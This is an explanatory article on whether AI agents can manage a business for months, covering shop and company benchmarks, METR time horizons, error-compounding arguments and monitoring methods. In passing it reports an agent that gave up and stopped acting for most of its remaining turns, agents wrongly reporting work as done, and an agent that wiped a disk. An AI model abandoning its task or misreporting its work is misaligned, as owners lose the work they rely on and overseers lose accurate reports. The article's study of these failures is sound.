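# Can AI systems manage a business for months without their errors compounding?

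## What a long-running management task demands of an AI system

Andon Labs is a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems in working businesses. In the spring of 2026 it gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop on a three-year lease, and told it to run the business, including managing two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Other agents have run simulated shops and software companies for a simulated year or longer. People disagree about whether such a system can stock, price and staff a business for months, or whether its errors must eventually compound, with each mistake making later ones more likely or more damaging, until the business fails.

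### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, numbers set during training that stay the same unless someone retrains or replaces the model. The model works only from its context, the text it can read at one time, which has a maximum length.

A model becomes an agent when software called a harness runs it in a loop. The harness gives the model standing instructions, recent events and the result of its last action. The model then requests a tool, such as a function that changes a price or searches the sales records. The harness runs the tool and calls the model again with the result. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) puts agents of this kind in charge of a simulated online shop for 365 days. The simulation advances hour by hour, and the agent gets a turn every twelve hours,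 for a total of 730 turns. At each turn, the agent receives a summary of the shop's state and can use any of 26 tools until it ends the turn or runs out of time.

All this produces a lot of text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made an average of 7,257 tool calls per run (one complete attempt at the task, here one simulated year) with the simpler of the two harnesses that Shi and colleagues tried. Once the record outgrows the context, the harness has to drop old text or replace it with a summary. Shi and colleagues had each model summarise its own history. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a simulation in which an agent runs a software company for 500 days, the harness instead wipes the history at the start of every simulated week and keeps only the standing instructions and one file of notes that the agent can edit. Such a file is a form of memory, meaning notes that an agent stores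 outside its context and can read later.

Both methods lose information. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, report that generic summaries leave out details needed in later steps. A bigger context is of limited help, because models use material in the middle of a long text less reliably than material at either end, and they still start each session with no record of earlier work if the harness saves nothing. Notes can also be missing or wrong. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten a staff policy it wrote. In one MerchantBench run, Qwen3.7-Max, a model from Alibaba, mistook day 285 for the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty places in the shop's listings on day 282, with 83 days left.

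A test result reflects both the model and its harness, because the harness determines what the model sees and when it acts. The result is therefore limited evidence about the model alone. Shi and colleagues ran eight models in two harnesses. The richer harness, which adds memory, planning and the ability to run code, raised final net assets by 53.3% on average, but one model did slightly worse with it. When Chen, Narasimhan and Liu moved two of the strongest models in CEO-BENCH from a minimal harness to commercial ones built for programming, the models took fewer actions per simulated day and earned less.

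### How managing differs from finishing a task

Most tests of AI agents are like fixing a bug. The goal is clear, the work is short, and the agent quickly learns whether it succeeded. In a typical test, every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same code, so mistakes from one attempt don't carry over to the next.

A shop starts each day with the cash, prices and reputation left from the day before. In MerchantBench, refunds, late shipments and bad reviews lower the shop's rating, which affects demand for every product on sale. One poor choice of product therefore also reduces sales of the others.

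The system must also make the same decisions repeatedly, and they all draw on the same money. When a customer orders something from the simulated shop, the shop must buy the item from a supplier at once, but the customer's payment arrives only after delivery and a further delay. The shop can therefore run out of cash because a product sells very well. Pricing decisions thus affect how much cash the shop has, which limits what it can offer the next week.

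Feedback is late and unreliable. The software company in CEO-BENCH pays for research weeks before it sees any benefit, and the project may fail. The agent can't see how satisfied its customers are and has to infer it from cancellations, support records and complaints on a simulated social network. In MerchantBench, the outcome of each order depends partly on chance, with odds set by the product's risk profile, so a refund may reflect a bad product or bad luck. An agent that drops a product after one refund may be overreacting, but waiting for firm evidence costs money. Even a perfect manager would have some bad outcomes, so losses are not a reliable count of errors.

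The system must also deal with customers, suppliers and staff, who have their own interests and respond to how the business treats them. A shop assistant, for example, may resign if the system moves their shift at short notice. The simulations capture only part of this because their customers are mostly formulas with a budget and a quality threshold, although CEO-BENCH does make the agent negotiate with business clients through offers, counter-offers and silences.

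Finally, the work has no natural end. Chen, Wang and Qu define a task as a desired end state with a checkable criterion for having reached it, and a shop has no such state. The simulations stop at an arbitrary point, day 365 or day 500. An agent can therefore fail by ceasing to manage the shop, a kind of failure that is rare in bug-fixing. In one MerchantBench run, Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover. It took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 turns, although it still had workable options.

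### Never erring, never failing for good, and losing only so much

Someone who asks whether an AI can run a business reliably may mean one of three things. They may want to know whether it makes no errors, whether it finishes the task without an unrecoverable error (one that no later action can undo, such as bankruptcy or a payment that can't be reversed), or whether it keeps losses within a level the owner accepts.

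Hardly any human manager avoids mistakes entirely, and the human results in MerchantBench show how little that can matter. Shi and colleagues had three people without experience in online selling run the same shop. They paid 5,622 yuan in fines on average, more than twice as much as the most heavily fined combination of model and harness, and about one in eight of their orders went wrong. But they finished with 217,610 yuan on average, compared with 59,460 for the best combination, and the fines came to less than 3% of their final total. The fines were high largely because the human shops handled far more orders, and some of the problems were due to chance. But the people also made real misjudgments. They tried more expensive products, found that some sold poorly, and went back to cheaper ones.

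An AI agent can likewise make a mistake and still keep its losses tolerable. In the Qwen3.7-Max run with the wrong end date, the agent made an elementary mistake and corrected it only after day 285 had passed. Yet the three runs with that model and harness each started with 3,000 yuan and ended with an average of 59,460. Given the spread that Shi and colleagues report, none can have ended below about 13,000.

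An AI system can avoid bankruptcy and still lose an unacceptable amount of money. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, survived all 500 days of CEO-BENCH in each of its three runs, but it started each run with $1 million and its best run ended with $75,126. An error can also be unrecoverable without threatening the business. For example, a $50 payment to the wrong supplier may be gone for good, but it wouldn't force a shop to close. To survive, the system must avoid unrecoverable errors that are large enough to end or cripple the business.

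If a system's losses must be acceptable, someone must also specify what loss is acceptable and over how many attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in its best CEO-BENCH run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. The three runs average almost $3.8 million on a stake of $1 million, which an investor with a hundred such companies might happily accept. A shopkeeper with only one shop needs reliability, meaning that the system consistently does what its task requires. A best run or an average can hide a lack of reliability.

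### Measuring how long a task is

The horizon of a task is its length, measured in steps, in days or in the time a skilled person would need. There is no fixed conversion between these units. Over the same simulated year, in the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol made an average of 7,257 tool calls and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 660. Anyone who argues from the chance of an error per step therefore has to define a step.

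Human time is the unit behind the field's best-known figure, the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, begins with people. Professionals in software, machine learning and security carry out most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times; for some tasks it has to rely on estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times. To the results METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of human length *t*, and one can write that curve as

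P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H* the chance is exactly one half. *H* is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The same curve yields an 80% horizon, H × (1/4)^(1/b), which is shorter and adds no independent information, since it rests on the same two fitted numbers.

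A 50% success rate is a poor standard for running a shop. One of the measure's main authors points out, in a note for METR (2026), that some work is worth handing over only at success rates of 98% or more, and that estimating a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. Even the 50% horizon is imprecise. METR estimated it at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If management is similar, an agent will handle some kinds of decision well all year and get others wrong whenever they come up.

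How long a task takes a person is only a loose guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The kind of work affects difficulty at least as much as the length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models.

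METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, using METR's figure of 167 working hours a month, and METR has called its time-horizon values above 16 hours unreliable, but comparing these numbers doesn't show that a year of shopkeeping is far out of reach. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, a year of running a shop would be a one-day task done 365 times if each day were independent of the last. It is harder than that because the effects of each day's decisions carry over into later days, and how much harder depends on the business.

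CEO-BENCH offers evidence that the length of a run does not by itself determine how hard it is. A fixed program with no language model ran the company for all 500 days by holding prices steady and adjusting capacity to recent usage. It ended with $15.8 million, more than any model, though its designers had searched through many settings to find the best one. In a 50-day version of the simulation, every model tested still finished with less cash than it started with. This second result is weaker evidence, because a company that opens without customers and goes weeks before earning anything may have little chance of making a profit in 50 days.

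METR's tasks also leave out much of what a manager does. They are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and as of January 2026 none involved repeated exchanges with a person. METR's note concludes that even a "3-year" horizon would leave open whether the AI could do a three-year job alone or only with a manager's regular feedback. METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. When asked to design new evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

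### Where the two sides part

Some argue that an AI agent will make a fatal mistake if it runs for long enough, because every step carries some chance of error, the task takes thousands of steps, and an error left in the accounts or notes distorts later decisions. Others argue that the agent is a machine like any other. Its weights do not change in use, so as long as its inputs stay stable, last month's tests are a good guide to next month's behaviour, and people can monitor the system and correct its faults.

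Each side relies on facts that the other disputes. The argument from accumulation assumes that errors persist, so it depends on whether agents can notice a mistake and remove it and its effects before the business fails. In MerchantBench, the wrong end date lasted a few days. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, and its range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

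The argument from the fixed machine holds only if the system and its inputs stay the same, or change slowly enough for testing to keep up. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Andon Labs' founders intend to replace Luna's model whenever a better one appears. Customers, suppliers and competitors also change, and the founders don't control how or when.

It also needs supervisors who catch errors in time. They will see little sign of a bad order on the day it is placed if the loss only appears six weeks later, but if they check every decision beforehand, they end up doing much of the manager's job themselves.

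## The argument that errors accumulate until the system fails

The best-known form of this argument comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. It starts from the way a language model writes. The model produces one token at a time (a word or part of a word), and each new token joins the text from which the model produces the next. Researchers call such a model autoregressive. LeCun lets *e* stand for the chance that any generated token "exits the tree of 'correct' answers", as he put it in posts that a Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

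P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

because the model has to stay inside the tree *n* times in a row. If *e* is 1%, the chance is 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. LeCun accepts that training can make *e* smaller, but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". A solution, he says, would need language models that are as fluent as today's without being autoregressive.

LeCun attached a condition to the formula. His slides for a seminar at New York University, which PPC Land quotes, give it "assuming independence of errors", meaning that a mistake at one token doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. He called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

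### How accurate each step has to be

An agent's steps are bigger than tokens, but the arithmetic is the same for tool calls, turns or days, provided that *e* refers to the same unit. Turning the formula round gives the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of a clean record drops to some level *s*. If *p* is its accuracy per step, then

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% chance of no error | Steps at 90% | Steps at 99% |
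|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 10,536 | 1,005 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the run ten times as long. This can be a reason for optimism because the gain looks small, but it requires a tenfold cut in errors. Razied, a LessWrong user who defends LeCun's argument, takes the pessimistic view. He argues that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat, yet it "merely doubles" the length of text that stays coherent.

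The right-hand column matters most to a shopkeeper. To have a 50% chance of completing MerchantBench's 730 turns without an error, an agent must average no more than one error in about 1,050 turns. For a 99% chance, the limit is one in about 72,600. These rates are hard to achieve if "error" means any mistake, but they may not be if it means only a mistake that closes the shop. The formula doesn't specify which of the two *e* should measure.

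### What LeCun argues in 2026

LeCun's recent case against agents built on language models, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), rests on three limitations of these models rather than on the formula. First, training a system to predict every detail works badly for the physical world, because much of the detail is unpredictable. Second, a pure language model has no world model, meaning something that predicts how a proposed action would change the state of the world. Third, developers can train a model on expert answers to common questions, but there are always many uncommon ones on which it may produce nonsense.

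LeCun's criticism of agents focuses on their lack of a world model. At Davos in January, he said he couldn't imagine agentic systems without the ability to "predict in advance what the consequences of their actions are going to be" (Fortune, 2026). In an interview with Gamble, *AI for the Real World*, he calls predicting consequences "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable". He makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where most of the reasoning is manipulating symbols. LeCun has a commercial interest in this argument. His company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion to develop world models by the time he lectured at Brown University (2026), and Gamble's firm is one of its investors.

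A manager needs to foresee consequences in many cases, since a large order placed today may leave no cash for next month's rent. But predicting them isn't "the only way" to run a business, at least a stable one. The fixed program that beat every model in CEO-BENCH didn't predict anything. In a sense its designers had worked out the consequences beforehand, when they searched for good settings, and the program couldn't have adapted if the market had started to behave differently.

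Sawtell-Rickson objects that a world model also makes errors, which add up as it predicts further ahead. According to 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, LeCun concedes that a world model's predictions may be inaccurate, but says that engineers could find and fix such failures more easily than a language model's fabrications.

### Half-lives

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, tried the same arithmetic on METR's results for 170 tasks, mostly in software. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate: for every minute of human work in the task, its chance of failing is the same, given that it hasn't failed yet. Its chance of success on a task of human length *t* is then

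P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

where *T*, the half-life, is the agent's 50% time horizon. Ord illustrates this with a working week. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

An agent's time horizon is much shorter when it must be highly reliable. An agent with a half-life of 10 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 3.2 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of under 9 minutes. Each further nine of reliability divides the length by ten. Halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon at every level of reliability, so the 99% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon after about six doublings. Ord estimated that this would take about four years, based on the seven-month doubling time that METR had measured by early 2025.

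Ord's constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR estimated horizons of 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which is within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which one failure ruins the whole, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate would predict. It was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. Ord warns that this may partly be an illusion, because pooling people of different ability produces a slower decline even if each person has a constant hazard rate.

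For management, the model's prediction depends on whether a year's work is one task or many. If it were a single task of 2,000 hours, a 99% chance of success would require a half-life of about 138,000 hours. If it is a long series of small jobs that can fail separately, the same 10-hour half-life means about 139 failures over the year, or roughly one every two working days. The half-life doesn't measure how serious each failure is, and a business might absorb 139 botched product descriptions but perhaps not 139 botched supplier payments. Ord also cautions that he doesn't know whether his model applies beyond METR's tasks.

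### How one mistake leads to others

LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at step 10 doesn't make a mistake at step 11 more likely. The formula therefore leaves out compounding in the strict sense, which an older line of research includes.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied programs that learn to copy an expert from records of the expert at work. A good driver's record contains few views from the grass verge. A program that copies the driver well on the road may therefore have no idea what to do once a small slip has put it on the verge. Suppose it picks a different action from the expert's with average probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and that each step can cost at most 1. Ross and Bagnell's result, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction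 to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it, is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where *J* is the expected total cost and *T* the number of steps. One factor of *T* is there because the first slip can come at any step. The other is there because, after it, every remaining step may go wrong as well.

The bound is a worst case, but some problems reach that rate of growth. Take a series of yes-or-no answers in which each depends on the one before, so a mistake makes all later answers wrong until a second mistake reverses the error. This matches a formula that Ross and colleagues cite from earlier work. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, 100 independent answers would contain 0.1 wrong answers on average, while 100 linked answers would contain 4.7. Over 1,000 steps, the averages are 1 and 284. A stock count carried forward from day to day behaves similarly if nobody checks the shelves.

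*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a LessWrong post replying to LeCun, quotes comments in which Razied makes the connection to language models. A model trained on human writing continues a text as if all of it were human writing, but as it goes on, more and more of the text is its own. Razied's example is a chess commentary in which the model writes that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model has no example to follow. It continues as if the statement were true and drifts into impossible moves. When Razied tried this with GPT-4, it did better than its predecessor, playing legal, decent chess for about 30 moves before it lost track of the board.

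Whether costs grow with the square of the horizon depends largely on whether mistakes can be corrected. Ross and colleagues show that if a single wrong action adds at most *u* to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε, where T is the length of the run and ε is the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches. When an expert could recover within a few steps, *u* stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the run. Their training method, DAgger, lowers ε by letting the learner act, having the expert mark the right action in each situation the learner reached, and retraining the learner on the enlarged dataset.

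Later theory removes the square in some cases even without such corrections. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed copying with the logarithmic loss, the standard training objective for language models, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. Their proof tracks the chance that a run departs from the expert's at any point. A run that departs can lose at most the total reward at stake, so the horizon doesn't multiply the loss a second time. The expected loss therefore grows in proportion to the horizon if each step can earn up to 1, and doesn't grow with the horizon if the total reward has a fixed ceiling.

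This holds when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's class of possible policies includes the expert's, and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If a learner has separate parameters for each step, the quadratic growth returns. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the horizon in the worst case. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs didn't increase the learner's loss after scaling total reward to a fixed range.

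When the task is managing a shop, it is hard to check the condition that the class includes the expert's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) drops this condition and examines how close a model can come to the best one in its class. With ordinary next-token training, the gap widens as the sequence gets longer. With a modified version, the gap grows at most roughly in proportion to the sequence's length, and no objective of the same kind can do better.

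These theorems compare a learner with an expert whose behaviour it copies. They don't directly describe Luna or a MerchantBench agent, because no such expert demonstrated how to run these shops. The same mechanism still applies, though. An early mistake can put the agent in a situation that training did little to prepare it for, and the damage depends on whether the agent can return to a familiar one.

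### Testing the assumptions

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but questions whether it describes the systems people use. The formula assumes that errors are independent, occur at a constant rate and can't be corrected. It also depends on what counts as a correct answer.

The result depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong on average, but makes all its errors in one run out of ten, where it gets 10% of the steps wrong. It has a 90% chance of completing a run of 1,000 steps without error, compared with 0.004% if its errors were independent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length, which suggests that real errors cluster.

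The hazard rate also does not appear to be constant. Ord withdrew that part of his model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton's analysis found that the rate fell as a task went on for every AI model studied. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than a half-life predicts, and worse on very short ones.

LeCun describes a tree of correct answers, so more than one can be right, but his formula counts an answer as lost the first time it leaves the tree. The line between right and wrong is hard to draw in a shop, where two prices may be equally good and a slightly worse one costs little. About one in eight orders went wrong for the people who played MerchantBench. At that rate, the chance of handling even 100 orders without a problem is less than one in 600,000, yet they finished far ahead of every agent. The formula would have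 correctly predicted that they would make errors, but it would not have helped predict their profits.

In the LessWrong exchange, Razied makes a subtler version of the one-path assumption. He argues that if a model differs at all from the human writers it imitates, its text becomes exponentially less likely to be something a human would write as it gets longer, which takes the model further and further from its training. The post's author replies that this is true of almost any two sources that differ slightly, and that the model doesn't need to reproduce a particular sequence, only to take a next step that makes sense given what came before. Similarly, two competent managers would soon have very different order books without either being wrong. Razied later wrote that he had become less convinced that language models were doomed.

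The bluntest objection is to the assumption that errors can't be repaired. A commenter on the post argues that models can write down a wrong answer while reasoning, notice it and correct it, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer. When Sawtell-Rickson started a sentence with the claim that Mark Zuckerberg runs Apple, the model Llama 3 retracted the claim in some attempts and carried on with the false premise in others. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which a system that has gone wrong has some chance of recovering at each step, but reports no results. These replies show that repair is possible, but not how often it happens in a long job.

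LeCun gives a partial answer in his conversation with Manyika, where he says that systems in which one network generates many candidate answers and another picks the best are "no longer pure LLMs". By that standard, his original argument may not apply to a shop agent at all, because the harness supplies the agent with facts it didn't write, such as the bank balance and the day's orders. Those facts may help the agent notice a mistake it would never have found by rereading its own text, but they don't undo what it has already done. In the interview that 鉅亨網 reports, LeCun says that a user can retry a wrong piece of text, whereas a robot often can't take back a wrong movement, and he mentions coding agents that have wiped a disk by mistake. A shop agent's payments and dismissals are likewise harder to take back than text.

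### Certain failure without independence

One version of the argument survives most of these objections because it counts only unrecoverable errors and doesn't require independence. Let h₁ be the chance of such an error at the first step, h₂ the chance at the second step given that none has happened yet, and so on. The chance of getting through *n* steps is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

Each of these chances may depend on everything that has happened so far. But if none of them falls below some positive number δ, the product is at most (1 − δ)^n. This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so a system that runs forever is certain to fail eventually.

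The proof depends on the floor. If the successive chances of failure were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the system would have a 50% chance of surviving forever. If they fell more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, failure would still be certain. A real business plausibly has such a floor, because circumstances change and an unfamiliar situation could always lead the agent into a ruinous decision. But the same reasoning applies to human managers and to any shop that could burn down, so it can't by itself show that an AI is unfit for the job.

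The argument also gives no useful estimate of when the system will fail. If the chance of a fatal error stayed at one in a million per day, it would take about 1,900 years to reach even odds of failure. Luna's shop has a three-year lease, or 1,095 days. To have a 99% chance of finishing it without a fatal error, an agent would need a daily risk of no more than about one in 109,000. An agent could meet that strict requirement and still be certain to fail eventually, though a few months of trading without disaster would be far too little to confirm that it had met it.

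The proof also doesn't measure how much damage a failure does, because all unrecoverable errors count the same in it. If the agent can pay only from an account that holds $5,000, with no credit, one bad payment can cost at most $5,000, even if a bad payment is certain to happen eventually.

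## The argument that a fixed system can be monitored and corrected

A shop agent's weights are the same on its three-hundredth day as on its first, so it doesn't get worse through fatigue or lost training. The agent may still act differently in identical situations, because the software usually picks each token partly at random, but an output that has a 2% chance for a given input today will have the same chance next month. If the mix of inputs also stays the same, so does the overall error rate, and the owner can measure it before handing over the shop.

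If an agent gets 20 of 1,000 sample invoices wrong, for example, the owner can expect an error rate between about 1.2% and 3.1% on later invoices of the same kind (a 95% confidence interval). Rare errors need far more testing. To show with 95% confidence that a fatal error happens less than once in 10,000 steps, the agent would have to complete about 30,000 test steps without one. A developer can divide such a test among hundreds of identical copies of an agent, whereas no human manager could complete it.

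Using copies of the same system also makes mistakes easier to correct. When an agent keeps making the same mistake, developers can record it, change the instructions or add a check to the harness, and rerun the old tests. The fix then protects every shop that uses the system. If an agent always fails at certain jobs, as GPT-5 did at some of METR's tasks, an owner who knows which they are can give them to someone else. But an undiscovered fault is also in every copy, so a whole chain of shops could place the same bad order on the same morning.

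All this depends on stable inputs, but an agent partly creates its own. It reads notes it wrote earlier and runs a shop that its past decisions have changed.

The people who build these systems make narrower, differing claims. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, argue that engineers should give agents tiny tasks instead of human job titles. Engineers could then exploit the "machine-like nature" of language models and correct errors as other computing systems do. Andon Labs' founders expect AI to be able to do the whole job. Axel Backlund told Observer that they are "quite sure that A.I. will have the capabilities to be managers". His co-founder Lukas Petersson wants to automate every part of an organisation, and says the parts where this fails show how far away that future is. Their forecast doesn't depend on the weights staying fixed.

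### A model with repair

LeCun's formula, (1 − e)^n, gives the chance of never making an error. If the agent can also repair errors, the owner may care more about how much of the time something is wrong. Suppose that an agent with no open error makes one with probability *e* at each step, and that an agent with an open error repairs it with probability *r* at each step. In the long run, errors must open as often as they close. The share of steps with an open error, *x*, therefore satisfies

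e(1 − x) = r·x, so x = e / (e + r)

With *e* at 1% and *r* at 20%, the agent spends 4.8% of its time in error over a long run. If it starts with no errors, its chance of having an open error is 4.3% after 10 steps and 4.8% after 30, and then stays at that level. If *r* were only 1%, the agent would spend half its time in error.

Miranda expects repair to come from a verifier, a checker that accepts or rejects each piece of work. On this view, the important comparison is between language models with a verifier and those without one.

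Some errors can't be repaired. If one error in a hundred is of this kind, each step has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an unrecoverable error, and the chance of completing 10,000 steps without one is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%. The table compares the three quantities. Its figures for open errors come from the model before unrecoverable errors are added.

| Steps | Chance of no error at all | Chance of an open error at that moment | Chance of no unrecoverable error |
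|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 4.8% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 4.8% | 90% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 4.8% | 37% |

So both sides can be right, because they are talking about different quantities. As the run gets longer, the chance of making no errors falls quickly toward zero, and the chance of avoiding an unrecoverable error does so more slowly, but the share of time spent in error doesn't grow. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that repairs its errors would still make about 95 of them, but the losses would grow in proportion to the length of the run. The shop's income grows that way too, so a business that can cover these losses in its first month can probably cover them in its twelfth.

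The model's weak point is that it uses one repair rate for every error. Suppose instead that 90% of errors are slips, which the agent has a 50% chance of repairing at each step, and 10% are false beliefs, which it has a 0.1% chance of repairing at each step. With *e* still at 1% overall, the agent would have an unrepaired slip 1.8% of the time and a false belief 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8's long-lasting mistake about removing weak products in MerchantBench looks more like a false belief than a slip.

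### Noticing that the error rate has changed

Factories have long used statistical process control to detect when a process has changed. Walter Shewhart, an American physicist and engineer, devised its main tool, the control chart, in the 1920s. The user measures the process while it is running normally to get a baseline rate. The user sets control limits, usually three standard deviations on either side of the baseline, and investigates any result outside them.

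In a large shop, staff might count 200 randomly chosen products each week, compare the counts with the agent's stock records and correct any mismatch. If 2% of the records are wrong in a normal week, the average is four errors, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 1.98. An upper limit three standard deviations above the average is 9.9, so ten or more wrong records would trigger an alarm. If the error rate stays at 2%, a false alarm occurs about once every two and a half years. If the rate triples to 6%, the first count has a 77% chance of triggering the alarm, and the chance that at least one of the first two counts does so is almost 95%. If the rate doubles, the alarm takes three to four weeks on average.

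The chart detects change, so it can't reveal a fault that was there from the start. If an agent has overpaid every supplier by 10% since the first day, the overpayment is part of the baseline. The method also needs errors that are common enough to count. When the risk is one ruinous payment in 10,000, the first error on the chart may be that payment. An owner can partly address this by charting near misses, such as payments that the harness blocked for exceeding a limit. Somebody must still find the cause of each alarm, because extra mismatches could come from the agent, a careless supplier or a thief.

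### Giving the checking to a separate auditor

An error can remain for days between weekly counts. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that checks the work after every subtask. One agent, the manager, keeps the record of the task and sets the next subtask. Another, the executor, carries it out with a fresh context. A third, the auditor, inspects the result but can't change it. The manager doesn't rely on the executor's report alone and marks a subtask as complete only if the auditor has found evidence for it. In the repair model, this should raise *r*, especially when the error is wrongly believing that a job is done.

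The main test was WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks that combine graphical programs with typed commands. The success rate of Qwen 3.7-Plus, an Alibaba model, rose from 51.8% with an ordinary harness to 80.7% with the new one, which used 2.3 times as many tokens. In one task, the agent in the ordinary harness retried an unresponsive window for more than 400 steps. With the new harness, the record listed what was still missing, and later executors collected it.

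Results were more modest on harder desktop tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The share of tasks that the same model fully completed rose from 2.8% to 8.3%, but this comparison also changed how the agent could operate the computer. Ma and colleagues note that auditing can't supply an ability the model lacks. In their main experiments, the same model played all three roles, so an auditor could easily miss what the executor had missed.

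### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers can also try to stop an error before it takes effect. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann studied how to build a dependable machine from parts that fail at random. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed that this was possible because animal brains carry out long computations with noisy components.

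His basic device takes three copies of a yes-or-no signal and passes on the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability *x*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. Copies that are wrong 1% of the time give a majority that is wrong 0.03% of the time. But the part that takes the vote can also fail. If it reverses its output with probability ε, the chance of a wrong result is

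x′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

If each part has an error rate ε of 1%, voting at every stage keeps the error near 1.03%, regardless of the number of stages. Without voting, a single signal that passes through 100 such parts would be wrong 43% of the time.

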